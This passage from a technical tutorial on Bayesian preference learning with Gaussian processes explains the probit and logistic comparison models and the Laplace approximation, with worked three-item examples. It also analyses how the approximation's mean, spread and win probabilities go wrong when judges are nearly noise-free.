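Their 2021 paper reports a skewness as large as −1.3 after at most about ten comparisons on the same wavy function. The sign is negative because they subtracted the best item's reward from the others', which puts the long tail on the side of large deficits. The paper gives a prior variance of 0.02 and s = 1 for this example. With rewards that small relative to the noise, the skewness could be at most a few hundredths, so the calculation probably used much less noise than the paper states.

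### Logistic noise

The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model is

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b))/t)),

where t sets the noise level. Logistic noise with standard deviation s has t = √3·s/π, or about 0.55s. The logarithm of this factor is also concave, so the posterior again has a single peak. It is also skewed, since the cuts are still one-sided. For one comparison with τ = 1 and s = 1, the posterior mean of the difference is 0.58, compared with 0.56 under the probit model.

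The two models differ most when a much worse item wins. If the item is worse by 5s, its chance of winning is about 1 in 3.5 million under the probit model and 1 in 8,700 under the logistic model. A single careless answer can therefore distort a probit posterior more than a logistic one.

The skew-normal theorem doesn't apply when the noise is logistic, because it requires the rewards and the perceived differences to be jointly Gaussian. *An Extension of the Unified Skew-Normal Family of Distributions* (Onorati and Liseo, 2022) recovers part of the result for regression with a fixed set of coefficients. It treats each logistic variable as a Gaussian variable with a random variance. Given one such variance for each observation, the posterior is unified skew-normal. Averaging over the variances gives a posterior in a larger family, the *perturbed unified skew-normal*. *Bayesian inference for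 logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables* (2012) adds a different set of random variables. Given those variables, the coefficients are Gaussian at each step of a sampler.

The perturbed family does not extend directly to functions, because a process needs a family that still applies when we drop some items or learn the rewards of others. Liseo and Onorati (2026), in *Beyond SUN distributions for Bayesian binary regression*, propose a modified family that meets this requirement and use it to extend the skew Gaussian process to logistic noise. They describe this extension as work in progress.

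## The Gaussian approximation: mode, curvature and prediction

The Laplace approximation replaces the integrals that the exact posterior requires with an optimisation and some linear algebra. It finds the highest point of the posterior and the curvature of the log density there, then uses the Gaussian that matches both. Chu and Ghahramani worked out the details for comparison data. BoTorch, an open-source Python library for optimising with probabilistic models, implements their method.

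The running example in this section has three items, at 0, 1 and 2 along a single feature, with v = ℓ = s = 1. The prior covariance is 0.61 between neighbours and 0.14 between items 0 and 2. A person makes two comparisons and prefers item 1 in both.

### An objective with a single minimum

The rewards that maximise the posterior also minimise its negative logarithm. Without constants, this is

S(**f**) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**, where zₖ = (f(aₖ) − f(bₖ))/s

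and item aₖ beat item bₖ in comparison k. The first term is large when the rewards make the observed answers improbable. The second is large when the rewards are improbable under the prior. The minimiser of S is the *MAP estimate*, **f**_MAP.

S is convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. The proof of convexity starts with the term for a single comparison, −ln Φ(z). Let φ be the standard normal density and r = φ(z)/Φ(z). The term's first derivative is −r, and its second is r(r + z).

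Since r is positive, the second derivative is positive whenever r + z is, or equivalently whenever φ(z) + zΦ(z) is. The derivative of φ(z) + zΦ(z) is Φ(z), because the other two terms cancel. Since Φ(z) is positive, the expression increases with z, and it tends to 0 as z goes to minus infinity, so it is positive everywhere. Chu and Ghahramani state this inequality without deriving it.

Now move all the rewards at once in some direction **y**. Each zₖ changes at the rate (y(aₖ) − y(bₖ))/s, so the second derivative of S along **y** is

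Σₖ wₖ(y(aₖ) − y(bₖ))² + **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y**, where wₖ = rₖ(rₖ + zₖ)/s².

The first part is never negative, and if K is invertible, the second is positive for every nonzero **y**. S also grows without limit as the rewards become large, so it has exactly one minimum.

The proof needs the prior, because the likelihood alone has no maximum when an item always wins, as item 1 does in the example. Bıyık and colleagues also use the mode of the posterior, since their formula adds the log prior before maximising, although they call this point the "mode of the likelihood".

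### Finding the mode

At the minimum, the gradient of S is zero:

K⁻¹**f** − **β** = 0, so **f**_MAP = K**β**.

The vector **β** has one entry per item. Each comparison adds r/s to the winner's entry and subtracts r/s from the loser's. The value of r is 0.06 when the winner's reward was 2s above the loser's, 0.80 when the two rewards were equal, and 2.37 when the winner's reward was 2s below, so unexpected results move the estimate most. Multiplying by K spreads these adjustments to similar items.

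Because **β** depends on the rewards, K**β** is an equation to solve and not a formula to evaluate. In the example, symmetry reduces it to one unknown. Both comparisons have the same z, so **β** = (−r, 2r, −r), and multiplying by K gives

f(0) = f(2) = 0.078r and f(1) = 0.787r.

Item 1's lead z must therefore satisfy z = 0.709·φ(z)/Φ(z). The solution is z = 0.399, with r = 0.562, and the MAP estimate is (0.04, 0.44, 0.04). Items 0 and 2 have slightly positive rewards, although they lost their only comparisons, because the kernel correlates their rewards with the winner's.

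Larger problems need a numerical search, usually Newton's method. At the current guess, the method replaces S with the quadratic function that has the same value, slope and curvature, and then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic:

**f**_new = **f** − (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹(K⁻¹**f** − **β**).

Here Λ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term of S, and the program recomputes **β** and Λ at every guess. When it starts from zero rewards, the estimated lead of item 1 is 0.390 after one step and 0.399 after two, which is correct to three decimals. To avoid overshooting, a program can halve any step that fails to reduce S. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, use the same iteration for yes-or-no labels and report that it usually converges quickly.

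*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) contains two misprints that anyone programming the method from it needs to correct. First, it subtracts the Newton step, which should be added because the gradient is defined as that of the log posterior. In the example, this error would make the first step put item 1 behind by 0.39 instead of ahead. Second, the printed second derivative has its squares in the wrong places, which gives 1.60 instead of 0.64 at z = 0.

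To find the MAP estimate, BoTorch starts from each item's wins minus its losses, rescaled and with a little random noise added. It passes the gradient and curvature of S to a standard equation solver, then takes two Newton steps. The Newton steps let it track how the MAP estimate depends on the kernel's parameters, which is necessary for fitting those parameters.

### From curvature to covariance

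Near the minimum, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

S(**f**) ≈ S(**f**_MAP) + ½(**f** − **f**_MAP)ᵀ(K⁻¹ + Λ)(**f** − **f**_MAP).

There is no linear term because the slope is zero there. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−S), so the approximate posterior is Gaussian, with mean **f**_MAP and covariance

(K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹.

The *curvature matrix* is Λ evaluated at the MAP estimate. A precision matrix is the inverse of a covariance matrix, so the formula adds the precision from the comparisons to the precision of the prior. The posterior is narrow where S curves sharply. The formula holds for any Gaussian prior, including the decision-tree prior of *DT-PBO*.

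In the example, wₖ is 0.562 × (0.562 + 0.399) = 0.54 for both comparisons. The variance of f(1) − f(0) falls from 0.79 under the prior to 0.55. The variance of f(0) − f(2) also falls, from 1.73 to 1.18, although nobody compared those two items. Both lost to item 1, which is weak evidence that they are about equally good.

The Laplace approximation is identical to ordinary GP regression on a set of invented measurements. Each comparison acts as if the person had reported a reward difference of

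s(z + 1/(r + z)), with noise variance 1/w = s²/(r(r + z)).

In the example, each win counts as a report that item 1 is better by 1.44, with a noise standard deviation of 1.36. The invented noise always exceeds s, because r(r + z) is always below 1. (The quantity 1 − r(r + z) is the variance of a standard Gaussian known to exceed −z, so it must be positive.)

The method for sampling the exact posterior uses the covariance K − KDᵀ(DKDᵀ + s²I)⁻¹DK. The Laplace covariance has the same form, but a larger variance, 1/wₖ, replaces s² for each comparison. The extra variance accounts for uncertainty about the sizes of the perceived differences. Because the approximation represents this uncertainty with a symmetric distribution, it loses the exact posterior's skewness.

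### The comparisons as a weighted graph

*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* writes Λ as a sum with one term per comparison:

Λ = Σₖ wₖ**h**ₖ**h**ₖᵀ,

where **h**ₖᵀ is row k of D, with 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each comparison therefore changes only four entries. It adds wₖ to the diagonal entries of its two items and subtracts wₖ from the two entries that link them. In the example, this gives

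| | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Item 1 | −0.54 | 1.08 | −0.54 |
| Item 2 | 0 | −0.54 | 0.54 |

This matrix is the graph Laplacian of a graph in which the items are points and each comparison is a line between two of them, with weight wₖ. If a pair is compared more than once, the weights add. The graph Laplacian is also named after Laplace, but it is a separate idea from the Laplace approximation.

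The comparisons have different weights, even though each is a single answer with the same noise. The table lists the weights for s = 1.

| Winner's estimated lead, z | Push on the rewards, r | Weight, r(r + z) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.37 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 1.53 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

A win that the fitted rewards made nearly certain adds almost no precision, while a surprising win adds a lot, up to a limit of 1/s². Which item won affects the matrix only through how surprising the result was. The covariance therefore depends on the outcomes of the comparisons as well as on which pairs were compared.

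In GP regression with Gaussian noise, the variance depends only on where the measurements are. Brochu and colleagues point out that someone who always measures at the most uncertain point could therefore plan the whole experiment in advance. This is impossible with comparisons, because the variance also depends on the answers. One of the algorithms in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* has to calculate the covariance under each possible answer and average the results before asking a question.

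The graph also shows which differences in reward the comparisons determine directly. If some comparisons cover only slow handovers and the rest cover only fast ones, no chain of lines joins the two groups. The comparisons then give no direct evidence about the difference in reward between the groups, so its estimate depends entirely on the kernel.

### Predicting items that nobody has compared

The comparisons affect the prediction for a new item only through the rewards of the compared items. Given those rewards, the GP prior implies a Gaussian distribution for the new item's reward. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the compared items' rewards therefore defines an approximate GP over all items, which Kuss and Rasmussen call a key insight.

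Let **k** be the list of prior covariances between a new item x and the compared items. If we knew **f**, the reward of x would have mean **k**ᵀK⁻¹**f** and variance k(x, x) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**. Averaging over the Gaussian approximation for **f** gives

mean = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**f**_MAP = **k**ᵀ**β**,

variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(I + ΛK)⁻¹Λ**k**.

The covariance between two new items x and y has the same formula, with k(x, y) in place of k(x, x) and the list of covariances for y in place of the second **k**.

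The mean is a sum of kernel curves, one centred on each compared item. In the example, the curve at item 1 has height 1.12, and the curves at items 0 and 2 each have height −0.56. At 1.5 they add up to 0.31. Differentiating the sum gives the slope of the estimated reward, which *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* uses to move towards better items.

A new comparison adds its own noise to the reward difference. If the difference between items x and y has mean μ and variance τ², the perceived difference is Gaussian with mean μ and variance τ² + s². The chance that it is positive is the *win probability*,

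P(x beats y) = Φ(μ/√(s² + τ²)), where τ² = Var f(x) + Var f(y) − 2 Cov(f(x), f(y)).

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* derives this formula step by step and uses it to predict which of two language models a person will prefer.

For a second comparison between items 1 and 0, μ is 0.40 and τ² is 0.55. Item 1 wins with probability Φ(0.40/√1.55), or 0.63. Treating the MAP rewards as certain would give Φ(0.40), or 0.66. Uncertainty about the reward difference always moves the prediction towards one half.

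| Position | Mean reward | Standard deviation of the reward | Standard deviation of the difference from item 1 | Chance of beating item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 45% |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 34% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 40% |

At 3, the estimate continues the decline from item 1 to item 2, and at 6 it has returned to the prior mean.

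The win probability depends on the covariance between the two items as well as their variances. The item at 1.5 is ahead of items 0 and 2 by the same 0.27, and those two have equal variances. Its win probability is 60% against item 2 but 58% against item 0, because the kernel correlates it more strongly with item 2, which makes the difference less uncertain.

### An inverse that does not exist

Chu and Ghahramani print the variance differently (their equation 18). In the notation used here, it is

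k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹**k**.

This can't be computed as written, because Λ has no inverse. Every row of Λ sums to zero, as in the table for the example, so multiplying Λ by the all-ones vector **1** gives zero. An invertible matrix can't turn a non-zero vector into zero. The shift ambiguity causes this, because it leaves the likelihood with no curvature along **1**.

The expression does work for classification, where each label depends on the reward of a single item. The curvature matrix is then diagonal, with positive entries on the diagonal, so it has an inverse.

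For an invertible Λ, we can take Λ⁻¹ out of the bracket:

(K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ = (Λ⁻¹(ΛK + I))⁻¹ = (I + ΛK)⁻¹Λ.

The right-hand side no longer contains Λ⁻¹ and exists even when Λ is singular, because the eigenvalues of ΛK are nonnegative and those of ΛK + I are therefore at least 1. Bıyık and colleagues use this form. BoTorch solves the equivalent linear system (ΛK + I)**p** = Λ**k**, which a comment in its code describes as more efficient and numerically stable than inverting two matrices.

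Brochu and colleagues repeat the formula with Λ⁻¹. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* also uses it, but first adds a small constant ε to the diagonal of Λ. This makes the matrix invertible but slightly changes the model. It reduces the variance as if someone had also scored every item directly, with noise variance 1/ε. The effect is negligible when ε is tiny, but a large ε would make the absolute level of the rewards appear to be known.

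The inverse of K can cause trouble as well, and it does not exist when an item appears twice. The covariance at the compared items is also equal to K(I + ΛK)⁻¹, which avoids K⁻¹. The same substitution turns the Newton step into

**f**_new = K(I + ΛK)⁻¹(Λ**f** + **β**).

A program can therefore run the whole algorithm without inverting either K or Λ.

### The common level stays uncertain

The shift ambiguity has a consequence that no change of formula removes. Define the common level of the rewards as the weighted average

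c = **1**ᵀK⁻¹**f** / (**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**).

Under the prior, the covariance of c with any difference f(i) − f(j) is zero. The factor K⁻¹ in c cancels the K in the covariance, which leaves 1 for item i minus 1 for item j. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so c is independent of all the differences. Comparisons depend only on differences, and so they carry no information about c. Its variance remains

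1/(**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**)

however many comparisons arrive. This is true of the exact posterior as well as the Laplace approximation.

In the example, this variance is 0.56. Each reward is the sum of c and a combination of differences, so no reward can have a variance below 0.56. Suppose the person makes 1,000 comparisons of item 1 with item 0 and 1,000 of item 1 with item 2, and item 1 wins 65% of each set. The standard deviation of f(1) − f(0) falls to 0.04, but that of each reward is still 0.75.

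Uncertainty should be read on differences in reward, either between the two items in question or from a fixed reference item. The error bars on individual rewards are misleading because, even after 2,000 comparisons, they make it look as if the model had learned very little. The table of predictions has the same problem on a smaller scale. The standard deviations of the rewards lie between 0.93 and 1.00, while those of the differences from item 1 range from 0.41 to 1.37.

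The level matters most when the compared items are close together relative to the length scale, because their rewards then rise and fall together under the prior. If 100 items were so far apart that their rewards were independent, the variance of the level would be only 0.01.

CUPID scores each language model by its estimated reward plus a multiple of the reward's standard deviation, which includes uncertainty about the common level. This uncertainty adds the same variance to every model, but it can still change the ranking. Suppose that, apart from the level, two models have variances of 0.01 and 0.25, and so standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.50. Adding 0.56 to both variances raises the standard deviations to 0.75 and 0.90, so the less familiar model loses most of its advantage in the score.

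*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) keeps the anchored kernel of their earlier paper. This kernel removes the free level if the reference item is among the compared items, and each item's variance is then the variance of its difference in reward from the reference. If the reference is far from all the compared items, the level remains nearly as uncertain as before.

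### What the calculation costs

Each Newton step solves a linear system with one unknown for each of the n distinct items. The time grows as n³, so doubling the number of items makes a step take about eight times as long. Extra comparisons among the same items add little time, because each one changes only two entries of **β** and four of Λ. After the fit, computing the mean for a new item takes about n multiplications, and computing its variance takes about n².

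Chu and Ghahramani measured this on 201 medical documents that experts had graded for relevance to a search query. They trained on between 100 and 1,000 pairs of documents with different grades. Their method took about the same time however many pairs they used. A competing method treated each pair as a separate training case, and its time grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2, so ten times as many pairs took about 160 times as long. The two methods predicted preferences about equally well.

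The advantage depends on recognising repeated items. Bıyık and colleagues give every comparison two rows of K, even if its items have appeared before. With 1,000 comparisons among 201 documents, K would have 2,000 rows instead of 201, and each step would take about 1,000 times as long. Their experiment with people used 15 questions per model, so K had only 30 rows and the extra computation did not matter. BoTorch merges items whose features are nearly identical, which keeps n small and prevents duplicates from making K singular.

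If every comparison involves two new items, then n = 2m and the cost is cubic in the number of comparisons after all. It is then cheaper to use the regression form of the covariance,

K − KDᵀ(DKDᵀ + W⁻¹)⁻¹DK,

where W is the diagonal matrix of the weights wₖ. Its inverse exists because the weights are positive, and the matrix in brackets has m rows instead of 2m, so solving with it takes about an eighth of the time.

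Memory grows as n². In double precision, K takes 8 megabytes for 1,000 items and 800 megabytes for 10,000. BoTorch stores D in full, although only two entries in each row are non-zero, so its memory use also grows with the number of comparisons. For 1,000 items and 100,000 comparisons, D alone takes 800 megabytes.

The MAP estimate and Λ both depend on K, so they must be recomputed whenever the kernel changes. According to a comment in BoTorch's code, if a program loads new kernel parameters but keeps the old MAP estimate and curvature, the resulting matrix may not be a valid covariance. BoTorch therefore refits after loading. Choosing ℓ and s by maximising the approximate evidence also requires a new fit for every trial value, because the evidence is computed from the same mode and curvature.

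## What the approximation gets wrong

The Laplace approximation replaces the skewed posterior with a Gaussian centered at the posterior's mode and takes its width from the curvature there. The Gaussian therefore has the wrong mean, because the mode of the posterior differs from its mean, and it is symmetric, so it misses the skew. The curvature at one point can also give the wrong spread for the whole distribution. These errors can make the win probabilities wrong too.

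In the three-item example of the last section, where s = 1, the errors are small. The MAP estimate puts item 1 ahead of item 0 by 0.40, and the exact posterior mean of this lead is 0.44. The chance that item 1 wins again is 62.6% under the approximation and 63.5% under the exact posterior. The approximation is much worse with the same two answers and a judge ten times as precise (s = 0.1). The MAP lead is then 0.23, but the exact mean is 0.68, and the chance that item 1 wins again is 74% under the approximation and 95% under the exact posterior.

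### One comparison at three noise levels

A single comparison shows where the errors come from, because its exact posterior has simple formulas. Let d be the winner's reward minus the loser's, with prior standard deviation τ. As before, z = d/s and r = φ(z)/Φ(z). The log posterior is flat where

z = (τ²/s²)·r,

and the MAP estimate of d is sz at that point. The precision of the approximation is 1/τ² from the prior plus r(r + z)/s² from the comparison. Substituting the equation for z gives the variance

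τ²/(1 + z(z + r)).

For τ = 1 and s = 0.1, the equation is z = 100r. Its solution is z = 2.38, so the MAP estimate is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.39. The table compares the approximation with the exact posterior for τ = 1.

| | s = 1, exact | s = 1, Laplace | s = 0.1, exact | s = 0.1, Laplace | s = 0.01, exact | s = 0.01, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (mean or mode) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
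| Standard deviation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Winner really worse | 25% | 27% | 3.2% | 27% | 0.32% | 44% |
| Winner better by more than 1 | 29% | 27% | 32% | 2.4% | 32% | 0.01% |
| Winner wins again | 67% | 65% | 95.5% | 72% | 99.5% | 56% |

With s = 1, no entry is off by more than a few percentage points. With s = 0.1, the approximation overstates the chance that the winner is really worse, putting it at 27%. It also understates the chance of a large gap, giving almost no probability to a gap above 1 when the true probability is about one in three.

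These probabilities depend only on the ratio s/τ, so the approximation can be good for one pair and poor for another in the same model. In the handover example, s is 0.71. For the two slow speeds, A and B, τ is 0.4, and after one win the approximation gives a 34% chance that the loser is really better, which agrees with the exact value. For A and the fast speed C, τ is 1.4, and the approximation gives 21%, while the exact value is 15%.

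### Separating the errors

The errors in the centre, spread and shape partly cancel. Correcting them one at a time for s = 0.1 shows how much each affects the win probability.

| Distribution of d | Winner wins again | Winner really worse |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | 72% | 27% |
| Same Gaussian, moved to the exact mean | 98% | 2.0% |
| Gaussian with the exact mean and standard deviation | 90% | 9.6% |
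| Exact posterior | 95.5% | 3.2% |

Most of the error comes from centring the approximation at the posterior mode instead of the mean. The mode is close to zero because the prior density is highest there and a small gap is enough to make the observed win probable. At d = 0.24, the winner is already 2.4 noise standard deviations ahead, so a larger gap would hardly make the win more probable but would be less probable under the prior. The mean is much larger because it averages over the long tail of bigger gaps.

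The approximation's spread is too small because it applies the curvature at the mode to the whole range, while the exact posterior's curvature changes quickly near the mode. At the mode, the prior contributes a precision of 1 and the comparison contributes 5.7. At d = 0.5, the comparison contributes less than 0.001. About 62% of the exact posterior lies above 0.5, where the density is essentially the tail of the prior.

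With many observations, the error in the spread is harder to predict. Kuss and Rasmussen compared the curvature that Laplace's method assigns to each observation with the corresponding value from expectation propagation (EP), which fits a Gaussian by matching means and variances. The largest values were too large under Laplace's method, but it also gave more small values. They found the combined effect on the covariance hard to characterise.

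Matching the exact mean and standard deviation doesn't remove the error caused by the Gaussian's symmetry. A Gaussian with a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.61 puts too much probability below zero, so it overstates the loser's chance of winning the next comparison. As the noise shrinks, the exact probability that the winner of a single comparison wins again approaches 100%, but a Gaussian with the exact mean and standard deviation never puts it above 91%.

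For the Laplace approximation, this ceiling is only 77%. It reaches that value when the noise s is about a quarter of τ, where the exact probability is 89%. At lower noise, the approximate probability falls.

### The limit of a perfect judge

The equation for z shows why it falls. As s shrinks, τ²/s² grows, so z grows too. But r falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so a small increase in z offsets a large increase in τ²/s². For very small s, z grows only about as fast as 2√ln(τ/s). It is 2.4 at s = 0.1τ and 4.8 at s = 0.001τ.

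The MAP estimate, sz, therefore tends to zero. The standard deviation is close to τ/z when z is large, so it also shrinks, but far more slowly. The ratio of the two is about

z²·s/τ ≈ 4(s/τ)·ln(τ/s),

which tends to zero because s shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. The win probability is Φ of a number no larger than this ratio, so it tends to Φ(0), or one half. At s = 0.001τ, it is already down to 51%. In the limit, the approximation becomes certain that the two rewards are equal, when the only evidence is a perfectly reliable judgement that they are not.

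Further comparisons do not change this limit if they are all consistent with one ranking. The exact noise-free posterior is the Gaussian prior restricted to a cone. The prior density is highest at the tip of the cone, the origin, where all rewards are equal. As the noise vanishes, the MAP estimate moves to the tip and the precision from the comparisons grows only logarithmically, so every approximate win probability tends to one half, even for pairs the person has already compared.

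In their tutorial, Benavoli and Azzimonti prove that the probit likelihood converges to the noise-free likelihood as the noise vanishes, and they use this to justify the probit model even for a judge known to be consistent. The justification holds for the exact posterior but not for the Laplace approximation. The noise-free density peaks on the edge of the cone, where it drops abruptly to zero, so Laplace's method has no curvature to measure there. Under the approximation, setting s close to zero because the judge is reliable gives worse predictions than setting it too high.

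Repeating the question helps little. If s = 0.1τ and the same item wins all ten comparisons, the exact chance that it wins again is 99.6%, but the approximation gives only 83%. Even a small positive gap makes each win nearly certain, so the mode moves only from 0.24 after one win to 0.31 after ten (for τ = 1).

### Where the probability lies in many dimensions

Kuss and Rasmussen explain the same failure in Gaussian process classification, where each observation is a yes-or-no label that depends on the latent value of one item. A positive label has the same effect on that value as a win has on a reward difference, so the formulas for one comparison also apply.

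Their simplest example has a single positive label, a prior N(0, 5²) and noise with standard deviation 1. The posterior mode is 1.9 and the mean is 3.9. The exact probability that the latent value is negative is 6%, but the Laplace approximation makes it 21%. Their plot shows that the approximation also puts too little probability on large positive values.

With many items, the mode can be even less typical of the posterior. A Gaussian density is highest at its centre, but in many dimensions very little of the volume is near it. A draw from a standard Gaussian in 767 dimensions almost always lies between 25 and 30 units from the centre, so most of the probability is in a thin shell that does not contain the mode. Each label then lowers the density in the half-space inconsistent with it, without removing it entirely. This shifts probability away from the origin, but the mode stays close to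 it.

Kuss and Rasmussen tested this argument on a 767-dimensional Gaussian. Its covariance matrix had one eigenvalue of 100, in the direction where all coordinates increase together, and the rest were 1. They restricted every coordinate to nonnegative values and drew samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The mode of the restricted distribution is still the origin. A short calculation gives each coordinate a mean of about 2.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.

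A histogram of one coordinate matched a Gaussian very well, so the error in this example comes almost entirely from the approximation's location rather than its symmetric shape. Kuss and Rasmussen consider Laplace's method completely inappropriate for such a distribution, even though a well-placed Gaussian describes each coordinate accurately.

They found the same pattern in real data, with a classifier trained on 767 images to separate handwritten 3s from 5s. For one training image, EP estimated the probability of a particular label at below 0.1%, which closely matched the Monte Carlo samples, while Laplace's method estimated it at about 18%. The prior standard deviation in this test was about 28 times the noise, a ratio at which the one-comparison formulas also predict large errors.

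The approximation was more reliable about which label was more probable than about the probabilities themselves. Kuss and Rasmussen show this on a classification problem with one feature, using kernel parameters they chose to suit Laplace's method. Its predictions were much too uncertain in part of the range, but its latent mean had the same sign as EP's, so both methods favored the same label. The approximation may therefore do little harm when someone needs only the more probable label, or the better of two items, but it can do a lot when they use the probabilities.

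#### From labels to comparisons

To apply the argument to comparisons, take ten items that are far apart in feature space, each with prior variance 1, and rank them from best to worst with nine noise-free comparisons. The exact posterior is the distribution of ten independent Gaussian draws sorted by size, so the expected gap between the best and worst items is 3.08. At the noise-free mode, this gap is zero. With s = 0.1, the gap at the mode is about 1.4, while its exact posterior mean stays close to 3.

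The approximation gives the best item a 99% chance of beating the worst, because a chain of nine comparisons links them. Neighbours in the ranking were compared directly only once. In the middle of the ranking, the approximation gives the better of two neighbours a 74% chance of winning again.

In the 767-dimensional example, the coordinates are nearly Gaussian because they can all rise together, away from the boundary at zero. Comparisons often don't allow this. Raising all rewards together does not help satisfy a comparison, because the differences between them stay the same. When one item beats many others, the effect is similar to that in the example, because raising that item's reward widens all of its leads at once. In a ranking built from neighbouring pairs, widening one gap tends to narrow the next, so the gaps stay close to the boundary and remain skewed. In a long noise-free ranking,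 the gap between two neighbours has a nearly exponential distribution, whose skewness is 2.

### Simulated preferences

Benavoli and colleagues (2021) compared the exact posterior with the Laplace approximation on simulated preference data. They used seven comparisons on a one-dimensional function and a squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 0.35 and a prior variance of 0.02. At the point 0.19, the approximation underestimated both the mean and the spread of the reward. The one-comparison table shows the same errors in centre and spread for low noise.

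The mismatch persisted as an optimiser requested more comparisons. The skewness of −1.3 mentioned earlier arose over four further rounds of this example. A single comparison cannot produce a skewness larger than 1 in absolute value, so the effects of several comparisons must have accumulated.

The computation probably used much less noise than the printed s = 1, as the large skewness already indicated. With s = 1, a single comparison would leave the mode and the mean within 1% of each other.

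Benavoli and colleagues also tested the approximation in their simulation with numerical scores on one side of the range and 30 comparisons on the other. The prior variance was 1 and the noise variance was 0.001, well inside the low-noise range. Where there were only comparisons, Laplace's method heavily underestimated the mean and the plausible range, while EP covered the long tail with a large variance. Where there were scores, the exact posterior, EP and Laplace's method coincided. All three methods used the same kernel parameters, so the differences come from the approximations.

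Takeno and colleagues object that the examples by Benavoli and colleagues are one-sided in a way that is uncommon in practice. This is a fair point about how much skewness to expect in a typical dataset, but Laplace's method can still be inaccurate at low noise. In low-noise tests with randomly chosen comparisons, Takeno and colleagues also find that the mode can lie far from the mean.

Benavoli and Azzimonti attribute the inaccuracy to the Gaussian's symmetry, which prevents it from matching the skewed posterior that comparisons produce. Kuss and Rasmussen attribute it mainly to the Gaussian's position. The one-comparison example supports both explanations. At s = 0.1, giving the Gaussian the exact mean and standard deviation raises the win probability from 72% to 90%, and restoring the skew adds the remaining 5 or 6 percentage points. Position matters more for Laplace's method, but symmetry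 limits every method that uses a Gaussian.

### When the approximation is good

The approximation is accurate when the log posterior is close to quadratic over the range where most of the probability lies. The curvature of log Φ(d/s) changes over a distance of about s in d, so the function is nearly quadratic over that range if the uncertainty about d is no larger than s.

When judgements are so noisy that the prior uncertainty is no larger than s, each comparison only tilts the prior slightly. This agrees with Kuss and Rasmussen's results for classification. When they varied the prior variance, Laplace's method and EP gave very similar results below roughly 1, the noise variance in their model. *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the limit at about 2.7. Kuss and Rasmussen's explanation is that when the signal is weak, the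 likelihood reduces the tail that disagrees with the label without cutting it off.

When s = τ, the Laplace approximation can be checked against an exact result for repeated comparisons of one pair. The prior then makes every win probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, so after k wins in m comparisons, the probability of another win is (k + 1)/(m + 2).

| Results for one pair, s = τ | Exact chance of another win | Laplace |
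|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 0 losses | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| 7 wins, 3 losses | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 10 wins, 0 losses | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| 100 wins, 0 losses | 99.0% | 98.7% |

Even with unbroken runs of wins, the approximation is only slightly underconfident at this noise level, with an error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

The Laplace approximation is also accurate when a few items have many mixed results, even if the noise is low, because wins in both directions bound the gap between their rewards on both sides. Suppose s = 0.1τ and each of two items beats the other once. The posterior of the gap is symmetric, so its mode and mean are both zero. For τ = 1, the exact standard deviation is 0.091 and the Laplace value is 0.088. After a single win at the same noise level, the Laplace standard deviation was too small by more than a third.

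However, precise judges rarely contradict themselves. At s = 0.1τ, a second answer agrees with the first 95.5% of the time. Mixed results then come mostly from pairs with nearly equal rewards, so the approximation can be accurate for these pairs but poor for pairs whose rewards clearly differ. It usually still gets their order right, but it understates the reward gap and the confidence that the data justify.

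A simple check is to compare the approximate standard deviation of a reward difference with s. In the one-comparison table, the ratio of the standard deviation to s is 0.8 at s = 1, 3.9 at s = 0.1 and 26 at s = 0.01. A more direct check is to compute the cubic term that the second-order expansion leaves out. At one Laplace standard deviation from the mode, the quadratic term changes the log density by 0.5. The cubic term changes it by a negligible 0.02 at s = 1, but by 1.1 at s = 0.1. This is about twice the quadratic term, so the expansion cannot describe the distribution at s = 0.1. Both checks take little computation once a program has found the mode.

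### Why more questions may not help

A standard result in statistics is that, for a fixed number of unknowns and under mild conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the number of observations grows. Under those conditions, the mode, mean and spread approach their Laplace values, so these errors vanish with enough data.

For preference learning, this covers a fixed set of items that people compare repeatedly, with enough noise that each side wins sometimes. It does not cover a learner that brings in new items with every question, because the number of unknown rewards then grows with the data. Kuss and Rasmussen give the same warning for classification, where every training case adds a latent value.

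*The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) gives error bounds that depend on d/√n, where d is the number of unknowns and n is the number of observations. This ratio is multiplied by factors that depend on the derivatives of the log posterior near the mode. With 20 items and 10,000 comparisons, d/√n is 0.2. If each question introduces two new items, then d = 2n and the ratio is 2√n, which is 14 after 50 questions and 141 after 5,000, so the bound becomes weaker as data arrive.

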